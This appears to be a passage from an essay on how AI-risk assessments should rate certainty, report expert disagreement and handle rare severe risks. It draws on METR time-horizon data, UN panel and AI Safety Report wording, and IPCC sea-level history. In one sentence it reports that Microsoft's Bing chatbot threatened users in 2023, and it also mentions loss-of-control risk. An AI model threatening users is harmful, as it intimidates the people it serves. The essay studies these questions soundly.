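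These sentences are sensible, but readers can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%, and "may" excludes almost nothing. Undefined words also make it easier for a report to contradict itself. Early on, the UN panel's report says that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", but later it says that improvement "is potentially accelerating". A certainty rating would have forced the members to decide which they meant.

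Bengio and colleagues are clearer when they report forecasts in numbers, because readers can then measure how far results differ from the forecast, which the word "likely" doesn't allow. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute saw a 50% chance that AI models would correctly answer 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The UN panel puts the leading FrontierMath score at 88% in 2026. Progress seems to have been much faster than the experts' middle estimate, though the two reports may not count exactly the same problems, and one result can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

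### Rating one claim

The UN panel says the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This claim is a good candidate for the IPCC's rating method because METR publishes the data behind it. The panel adds that, at this rate, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

A team has to know exactly what a claim means before rating how certain it is. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the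 model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours.

"Four to seven months" looks like a margin of error, but a chart in the UN panel's report shows that it covers different periods. There the doubling time is 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months after October 2024. In January, METR (2026) published estimates with a larger set of tasks, and these vary even more. The months and yearly growth below follow from METR's figures in days:

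| Period | Doubling time | In months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.5 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (interval 107–161) | 4.3 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days (no interval given) | 2.9 | 17-fold |

The last estimate is outside the panel's range, so the claim needs to include the period it covers and the systems' 50% success rate.

METR's work supports a higher evidence rating because it measures performance directly, on 228 tasks. But METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR changed its set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate of the doubling time since 2019 still uses older results for the three earliest models.

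The doubling time has little independent confirmation. Bengio and colleagues report a doubling time of seven months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, but this figure also comes from METR's research. The UN panel's chart also shows an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 tests. The index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. This supports the idea that progress sped up, but it can't confirm a doubling time in months. "Medium" seems the right rating for the evidence.

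Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the rating. In a note of 20 March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them could lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. In the January data, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 6.5 doublings. Cutting the last value by 30% removes half a doubling, so the average doubling time over that period would be only about 9% longer. The same correction would matter more over a shorter period with fewer doublings, such as the one since 2024. METR also fixed a statistical mistake on 3 March, after it had published the January estimates, and a careful team would recalculate those estimates before reporting them to a decimal place.

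Agreement depends on how precise the claim is. Agreement is high that growth is rapid, because every estimate shows it. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it found similar exponential trends in other fields. Agreement is medium on the rate of growth, because estimates of the doubling time range from about three to six and a half months.

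The UN panel's sentence is one of several findings that a team could draw from these data, and they don't all deserve the same confidence:

| Finding, for tasks like METR's | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025 | Medium | High | High |
| It doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| It has doubled about every three months since 2024 | Limited | Medium | Low |
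| It will keep doubling at one of these rates | Limited | Low | Not assigned |

METR's old and new task sets produce the same doubling time since 2019, so another team could reasonably give the second finding high confidence. But the two estimates agree partly because they use the same results for the earliest models.

The team has only medium confidence in the rate since 2023, so it should not call a doubling time of 107 to 161 days "very likely" or give any other likelihood. METR calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs, which leaves out errors in the human completion times.

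The wording has to stay close to what METR tested. In another note from January, METR (2026) reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Under GRADE, this would count as indirectness. The finding does not extend to ordinary software jobs or to work in general.

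The period a finding covers also needs a limit. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The tasks had become too easy to measure the best models properly. In mid-August that was still the latest entry in METR's log. A horizon above 16 hours can show that a model is very capable, but it can't establish whether the doubling time has since become shorter or longer.

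The finished sentence might read: "From 2019 to 2025, the length of self-contained software tasks that leading AI systems completed in half of their attempts doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period (medium confidence)." The traceable account would fit into half a page and give METR's three estimates, the five measured long tasks, the lack of an independent replication, the March correction and the reason the period ends in 2025.

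The panel's statement about tasks lasting days or weeks is conditional on the trend continuing, so the team should rate that condition separately. Going from 16 hours to four 40-hour working weeks requires 3.3 doublings, or about ten months at the rate since 2024 and 21 months at the rate since 2019. The arithmetic is certain, but METR's data can't show which rate will hold, or whether either will.

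## Reporting disagreement among experts

When the members of an assessment team disagree about a finding, they can publish only what they all accept, describe the range of views with the reasons for each, or publish the majority's conclusion with a statement by those who reject it.

Suppose eight of ten authors conclude that AI has reduced the hiring of young programmers, while the other two blame high interest rates. All ten could agree to the sentence "AI is changing entry-level work", but a labour ministry would learn almost nothing from it. If they described the range of views, the ministry would get both explanations and the data supporting each. If the two instead added a minority statement to the majority's conclusion, the ministry would get a clear conclusion and a page on the two dissenters' objections.

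### The case for consensus and the case against

A consensus is easy to use because a busy minister can read a single conclusion, and lobbyists will struggle to find a respected specialist who contradicts it. Hearing about a consensus also has some effect on the public. In a 2024 study in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of the agreement became more accurate and their belief in climate change rose slightly, but their support for public action did not increase.

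Agreement is also evidence in itself, as long as the experts reached it separately.

The best-known objection to emphasizing consensus comes from climate science. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that governments already accepted the basic science and now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. In their view, emphasizing consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, so policymakers focus on the published numbers and overlook extreme possibilities that the consensus may leave out or play down.

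In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the models of the time could not represent.

According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in *Science* called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level. The IPCC had warned in its summary that it could not exclude higher values, but it gave no number for them, and a figure of 59 centimetres is easier to remember than a caveat. In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for ice flow, and the top of its likely range under the highest emissions rose to 98 centimetres.

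Oppenheimer and colleagues were right that the published range could mislead people. But consensus may not have been to blame, because a team reporting a range of views would have had the same models. That team could, however, have asked individual specialists to estimate the missing ice, which would have quantified the warning.

Readers can also mistake an argument for a wider range for an argument for a higher one. The environmental news site Grist praised the article for showing that the consensus "most likely underestimates" future impacts. The article's abstract states only that consensus may exclude or downplay extremes.

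In *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argued that governments press advisers for a single answer even when specialists interpret the evidence differently or know too little to give probabilities. His example was a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave narrow margins of error, but their results differed so much that together they offered policymakers no clear answer. Stirling wanted advisers to give "plural and conditional" advice, presenting several defensible interpretations and the assumptions behind each.

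Advice that presents several interpretations lets a minister choose whichever suits her. Companies also have an interest in keeping disputes alive; a tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". It helps to state what each interpretation assumes, because the minister then has to defend the assumptions behind her choice. But the advice still needs some rule about which interpretations are defensible, or it will include every view that has a sponsor.

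### False balance and false certainty

Newspaper coverage of global warming is an example of what happens without such a rule. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied a random sample of 636 articles from the 3,543 they found on the subject in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002. Among the sampled articles that dealt with the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% mainly cast doubt on it.

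By then the IPCC had found a discernible human influence on the climate (in 1995) and attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases (in 2001). Reporters who quoted one scientist from each side were following a professional norm of fairness, but their coverage misrepresented the state of the research. The 53% covers 15 years, though, and equal attention was easier to justify in 1988 than in 2002. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for later years and found that by 2006 American newspapers no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus.

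Presenting comments from both sides can make experts seem more divided, even when readers also see how many experts take each side. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many members of an expert panel took each side of a question. Some participants also read one comment from each side. On questions where nearly all the experts agreed, these participants perceived less agreement than those who had seen only the counts. A minority statement in an assessment could have the same effect, so it should begin with the number of people who signed it and the finding it concerns.

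The opposite error is to present an open question as settled. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its advisers believed the virus spread mainly through large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. They had little evidence against spread over longer distances, and specialists in aerosols (particles small enough to float) disagreed with them. In July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal to recognise airborne transmission, and by the end of 2021 the organisation's guidance described it. In March the organisation could accurately have said, "We don't yet know how far the virus travels in air," which would have given schools and hospitals a reason to open their windows.

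False balance and false certainty both misrepresent the evidence, and a team that tries hard to avoid one can easily introduce the other. For example, an editor who has been criticized for years for quoting cranks may cut a serious objection.

### Telling a live dispute from a marginal view

Four tests help separate the two. None is decisive alone, and a team should apply them to the majority as well as to the dissenters.

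A team can first ask whether the dissenters have independent evidence. In the 1990s John Christy and Roy Spencer, later members of the Climate Working Group, had satellite measurements showing much less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface. They were a small minority, but they had different instruments and a long record, so the question was still open.

The next test is how each side responds to criticism. Other researchers found that Christy and Spencer had not allowed for the gradual fall of the satellites' orbits, and in 2005 a second group found a mistake in the pair's correction for the time of day. Christy and Spencer corrected their record, and its warming trend rose. It still shows less warming than other records, but the dispute is now over how fast the lower atmosphere is warming, rather than whether it is warming much at all. A view becomes marginal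 when its supporters repeat it unchanged after others have shown what is wrong with it. The majority did badly on this test in the dispute over airborne transmission, because it was slow to answer the aerosol specialists.

Relevant expertise is harder to judge in AI, where a single question can involve computer science, economics and security. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that respondents unfamiliar with basic terms from safety research tended to be less worried about catastrophe and were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. One such term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as money or computing power. The survey concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

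The correlation could also run the other way. A researcher who finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary, and knowing a term doesn't make anyone a good judge of the claim behind it. An assessment team therefore shouldn't disqualify sceptics for not knowing the terms. It could give them the argument in plain words and ask which step they reject. The survey also suggests that the two camps overlap, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

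The last test is to compare what each side predicts. The first full AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025, says that some of its experts thought risks such as losing control of AI were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years. A team could ask each group what it expects in the next two years that the other does not. These predictions could be checked in later editions, as the FrontierMath forecasts could. If both groups expect the same events, they may disagree only about the distant future, or about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values.

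A view that does well on most of these tests belongs in the main text, with its evidence. If a view fails most of them, a sentence explaining why the team rejected it is usually enough. Views in between are harder to judge, and for these the team should publish its answers to the four questions so that readers can disagree with them.

### What assessment bodies do with dissent

Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report, authors should state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The chair and secretariat try to reach consensus in the advisory panel, and if that fails, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

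One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used the option to record differing views in the interim report of May 2024. In that report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) promised to treat disagreement "with intellectual honesty". The report ends with a section called "Differing views", which has two entries, both from Seoighe. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on the effects of AI on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

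These objections concern tone and scope. Seoighe didn't dispute any particular finding, so the section doesn't show readers where the experts disagreed about the evidence. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page is more useful for that because it lists disagreements about whether AI has made real progress in causal reasoning, how fast capabilities will improve, and how great the risk of losing control is.

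Neither full report lists a section of differing views in its contents, although the rules also allowed such views to appear in footnotes. The option to include them formally applied only to the interim report and the January 2025 edition, but the UK government's page about the panel still described it in July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared. Perhaps nobody asked to use it. An appendix of differing views also embarrasses a chair who wants to announce agreement, so members may have settled for changes to the wording instead.

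The experts who wrote the 2025 report said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. The contributors largely agree on the "core findings", which are that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, that there is much more evidence for several risks, and that risk management is improving but insufficient.

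People with very different expectations could accept all three. For example, someone who worries mainly about fraud and someone who worries about human extinction can both call risk management insufficient but mean different things. The three questions on which contributors differ matter most for deciding how strict a law should be. A table showing how many contributors held each position would be more informative than the phrase "a high degree of convergence".

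The US National Academies also aim for consensus, but allow committee members to publish a dissent. In a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, most of the committee concluded that the move to smaller, lighter cars had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths on American roads in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that the link between fuel economy and safety was too complex and too poorly understood to support such an estimate. Their dissent gave detailed reasons and covered only one question, so Congress could see which number was in dispute.

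Under the British rules, the advisory panel has the right to record objections, but the writers and senior advisers do not. A writer who loses an argument about the evidence can resign or accept the text. Extending the right to writers would add a few pages at most, and the people who know the studies best could record their objections.

### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, it writes that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably "unanimous" was meant) and that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". In the executive summary, it doesn't name any question on which the members were divided.

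Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has smoothed over its disagreements. They think 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that a panel is valuable because it shows which points are contested. They ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and present competing views with the basis for each.

Quoting the panel as writing that "no member endorses every point" slightly overstates the case. The panel wrote that no member is *expected* to, which is compatible with most members accepting everything. The disclaimer also need not signal disagreement, since a specialist in children's rights can't vouch for a claim about computing power, and a panel that required everyone to endorse every sentence would publish very little.

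But the criticism is mostly right. "Broad consensus" could mean that 39 of 40 members agreed, or only 28, and readers can't tell whether the others disagreed or lacked the expertise to judge. The panel could fix this by polling its members on each of the eight main findings. For example, it might find that 29 members agree with a finding, four disagree and seven have no opinion. The poll could be anonymous, to protect members from pressure by governments or employers, and any member could choose to sign a statement of reasons. A poll would take an afternoon, so the short deadline for the preliminary report is a weak reason for not holding one.

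### Surveys, and two forecasts 20 years apart

A survey can reach many more experts than a panel has members, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is arguably a collection of tasks, yet the two wordings produced answers 69 years apart. Anyone comparing forecasts from different groups therefore has to compare the questions first.

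Two reports from 2026 forecast different AI milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that its median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its two forecasts are mid-2028 and mid-2030.

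If 2050 means the middle of that year, the forecasts are 20 to 22 years apart. Part of this gap exists because an automated coder would arrive before an AI that also outperforms lawyers, accountants and biologists. How large that part is depends on how long the remaining steps take. The delays in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed delay from automated coder to AGI | Implied date of AGI | Gap that remains | Share of the gap due to different questions |
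|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | mid-2030 to mid-2032 | 18–20 years | about 10% |
| 5 years | mid-2033 to mid-2035 | 15–17 years | about 25% |
| 10 years | mid-2038 to mid-2040 | 10–12 years | 45–50% |

AI Futures expects a fairly short delay because an automated coder would speed up AI research. On its own assumptions, then, most of the gap is real disagreement. But if the institute's experts also expect an automated coder around 2030 and think the other occupations will take another 20 years, the two groups disagree only about what happens after the coder arrives. The published forecasts can't show whether this is the case, so someone would have to ask both groups both questions.

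The institute's figure is also conditional. The year 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, meaning that most of the institute's panel agrees by then that it exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). This is a rough calculation, because the two medians may come from different people. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the conditional chance rose steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2070 (an invented figure), it would reach 62.5% in 2060. Removing the condition would then widen the gap by about ten years. Removing the requirement that most of the panel agree could narrow the gap, because experts may take years to accept that AGI has arrived.

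Averaging the forecasts would give about 2040, a year that neither group forecast and that matches no defined event. A government that planned for 2040 would be about ten years late if the AI Futures forecast is right about programmers, and about ten years early if the institute's median expert is right about everyone else.

A median can also hide disagreement within a group. If half of a panel says 2030 and half says 2070, the median is 2050, just as it would be if every member said 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had a median of 2047. The two medians are close, but the members of either group may still have disagreed widely. An assessment that uses such surveys should print the exact question and, beside each median, the range that covers the middle half of the answers.

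## Assessing rare and severe risks with little evidence

Experts often disagree most about severe events that have never happened, because they have no past cases to compare their predictions with. An assessment team with little evidence on such an event still has to write about it, and caution can be a reason for either stronger or weaker wording.

When evidence is weak and the possible harm is large, caution about claims and caution about harm lead to opposite actions. A researcher who is cautious about claims doesn't report an effect until the evidence for it is strong, while an engineer who is cautious about harm closes a bridge because of a crack that may turn out to be harmless. Statisticians call reporting an effect that doesn't exist a type 1 error, and missing one that does a type 2 error. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter standard of proof makes type 1 errors rarer and type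 2 errors more common.

### The ice missing from the sea-level projections

The West Antarctic ice sheet sits mostly on ground below sea level, and the floating ice shelves around it slow its flow into the ocean. If warming destroys the shelves, the ice could flow much faster. A collapse would raise sea levels by three to six metres over centuries or millennia.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC has dealt with the possibility of rapid changes in the ice sheets. The 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports left these changes out of their projection tables because the IPCC authors thought a large contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was improbable. Researchers then observed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models had simulated. In the 2007 report, the IPCC authors no longer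 called a large contribution unlikely and wrote instead that they could not assess its likelihood.

They still had to publish a projection. According to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), they could have used the existing models and explained their faults, presented several rough estimates, or labelled their figures a probable minimum. Instead they calculated the effects they understood and assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing at about their recent speed. This produced the range of 18 to 59 centimetres. In the full chapter, they estimated that faster flow might add as much as 17 centimetres under the highest emissions, but left this out of the total. Including it would have raised the top of the range to 76 centimetres.

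The summary for policymakers warned that higher values were possible, but Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned only for the printed range, though they don't count how many did. The UK's national assessment of 2009 was more careful and compared the IPCC's range plus the extra ice with its own high-end scenarios. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

The IPCC's next report, in 2013, provides better evidence of how readers take such warnings. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise and warned that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used these figures and had no IPCC author on the team. Four of the five treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, whereas the IPCC meant about 66%. Four also considered a larger contribution from Antarctica, but only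 one gave the IPCC's warning as a reason. Most of the professionals who wrote these assessments apparently missed or ignored the warning, which the IPCC had printed in the text and under the table.

In 2021 the IPCC quantified this warning separately from its main projections. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* lists the main projections of sea-level rise by 2100 as 28 to 55 centimetres under very low emissions and 63 to 101 centimetres under very high emissions. These cover only processes that the IPCC could project with at least medium confidence. It also published low-confidence projections, which also drew on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and on a survey of ice specialists. For each set, the IPCC took the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile that any of the methods gave, so a wide range shows that the methods disagree.

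The summary's chart has a dashed line for a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" under very high emissions. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the accompanying statement that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" cannot be ruled out. The line follows an 83rd percentile, not a maximum, and at least one method gave a 17% chance of a higher rise.

This is much more useful than the 2007 caveat, but the label is poor. The IPCC defines "low-likelihood" outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known". For the ice sheets it meant "not well known", but most readers will assume it meant "low". Readers may also not learn that the projection depends on very high emissions. NZ SeaRise, a New Zealand programme that passes both sets of projections on to planners, quotes the IPCC as saying that two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out", but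 omits this condition. Kopp and colleagues, who have all worked for the IPCC, leave it to future research to test whether the new presentation works.

### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 projection was part of a wider pattern. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and therefore tend to "err on the side of least drama". They attribute this to the values of science, because researchers admire restraint and distrust emotion, and a prediction of disaster feels emotional even when the evidence supports it.

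Their main evidence comes from comparing predictions with outcomes. In its 2001 report, the IPCC expected the sea to rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than in any of the models used for the 2007 report. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

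Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists, including Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many future scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Researchers had reason to be wary of giving warnings. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman promised that NASA would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

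Brysse and colleagues argue that political pressure can't explain everything, because geologists in the 1980s also resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry stood to lose from it.

The evidence for a general bias is weaker than the evidence for particular underestimates, partly because several of the comparisons cover the same years of sea-level data. There are also counterexamples. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's 1990 report predicted more warming than occurred. In 2013 the IPCC reported that 111 of 114 model runs had shown more warming for 1998 to 2012 than was observed. The claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 greatly overstated the threat, although it appeared in the volume on impacts and the thesis mainly concerns physical science. Slangen and colleagues (2022) found the 2013 sea-level projections highly consistent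 with observations since 2007. That counts against a lasting bias, though a few years of gradual rise can't show whether a projection is wrong to leave out a later collapse.

The 2007 authors may also have left out the ice because they had no reliable model of it. Several told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. To tell whether a dislike of drama or a lack of evidence explains such an omission, researchers would need to compare how assessments treat alarming and reassuring results that are supported by equally good evidence.

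Even if the thesis is right on average, a team can't correct for it by raising every estimate, because some estimates will already be too high. Applying the thesis to other fields is also risky. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, so AI researchers could be biased towards drama.

### How much evidence is enough

Weighing false claims against missed dangers involves inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

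In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that such judgements also arise long before scientists reach a conclusion. Pathologists who examined rat livers in research on the pollutant dioxin had to decide whether borderline growths were tumours. Counting them risked overstating dioxin's danger, and leaving them out risked understating it. Rudner and Douglas both rejected the value-free ideal, the view that scientists may let moral and political values influence what they study but not how they judge the evidence.

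The point at which a warning becomes worthwhile follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from staying silent when the danger is real. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does damage only if there is no danger. Silence has an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal when p × M = (1 − p) × F, which gives the threshold:

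p* = F / (F + M)

Above p*, a warning costs less than silence.

Suppose a city can build a flood barrier for €2 billion, and the barrier would prevent €20 billion of damage if the sea rises by 1.5 metres. An unnecessary barrier wastes €2 billion. Failing to build a necessary one costs €18 billion more than building it (20 − 2). The city should therefore build if the probability of that rise is above 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. At a probability of 15%, the expected cost of a wrong decision is €1.7 billion if the city builds (0.85 × 2) and €2.7 billion if it doesn't (0.15 × 18), so it should build. If the barrier would prevent only half of the damage, failing to build a necessary one costs €8 billion more than building it, and the threshold rises to 20%.

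Requiring 95% certainty before giving a warning means treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. That may suit a physicist announcing a new particle, but it would be a poor rule for flood planning.

In the barrier example, the city both issues the warning and acts on it. An assessment team only writes a report, so a false alarm does harm only if readers respond to it or trust the team less afterwards. The harm from lost trust can be large. NASA's ozone warning made the agency more reluctant to issue another one.

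### Can scientists leave the threshold to others?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the acceptable chance of contamination differs between them, so a scientist who doesn't know which will receive it can't choose one threshold that suits both.

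California has followed roughly this division of labour. In 2017, a team of scientists published a range of sea-level projections and an extreme scenario, without having to decide how safe a power station should be. The state's 2018 planning guidance then recommended using the 83rd percentile for projects where people could accept some risk, and the extreme scenario for those where they could accept almost none.

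Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that this too could be a mistake with serious consequences. In 2013 Gregor Betz answered that scientists can hedge a statement until nobody could reasonably doubt it, which leaves a chance of error too small to matter. For example, they can give a wide range instead of a single number, or write only that an outcome is possible.

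Katie Steele had raised a different difficulty in 2012. Policy advisers usually have to express their beliefs in a standard format that doesn't quite fit them, and choosing how to do so is a value judgement. If an IPCC author thinks that a probability lies between 85% and 95%, "very likely" (90–100%) may overstate it and "likely" (66–100%) understates it. Printing "85–95%" would solve that problem. But authors must also decide which figure to put in the headline and which in a footnote, and they can't avoid that decision by hedging. The 2007 authors published their extra 17 centimetres from ice where few policymakers would look.

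Jeffrey's division of labour is still the right default for an assessment, because governments differ in which losses they can tolerate. Steele's objection means the team should print the high-end figure beside the central one and explain why it chose its headline figure.

### The evidence dilemma

AI assessors call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 AI Safety Report that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. In the January 2025 edition, they also wrote that early measures could prove unnecessary, and warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make the risk impossible to reduce. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too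 late".

Bengio and colleagues describe the consequences of both a false alarm and a missed risk. The UN panel's sentence mentions only the consequences of a missed risk, which makes it closer to an argument for acting early. None of these statements gives a probability or says how severe either set of consequences would be, so governments can't use them to set a threshold for acting.

The dilemma is less severe if governments can get evidence sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the earlier wording and recommends mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence" on the opportunities and risks of AI models.

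Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They respond to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt far-reaching rules. California's governor, for example, insisted on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can delay rules that would produce that evidence. Companies disclose information selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

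A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules. They propose 15 measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU had enacted a duty to report serious incidents as of February 2025. California adopted such a duty for large developers later that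 year.

They support their case with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. These examples show that a demand for evidence can be a pretext, but not that any particular demand is one. The danger was also real in both cases, and a fair test of early action would include false alarms. The argument for process rules doesn't depend on this history, though, because such rules impose a fairly small burden and produce information whether the risk is large or small.

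### Are estimates of AI catastrophe good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction as evidence. Forecasters can derive a probability from similar past events or from a well-tested theory. Astronomers do the latter when they combine the physics of impacts with records of thousands of small asteroids. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

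In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers tenfold throughout her career, and nobody could tell from her scores.

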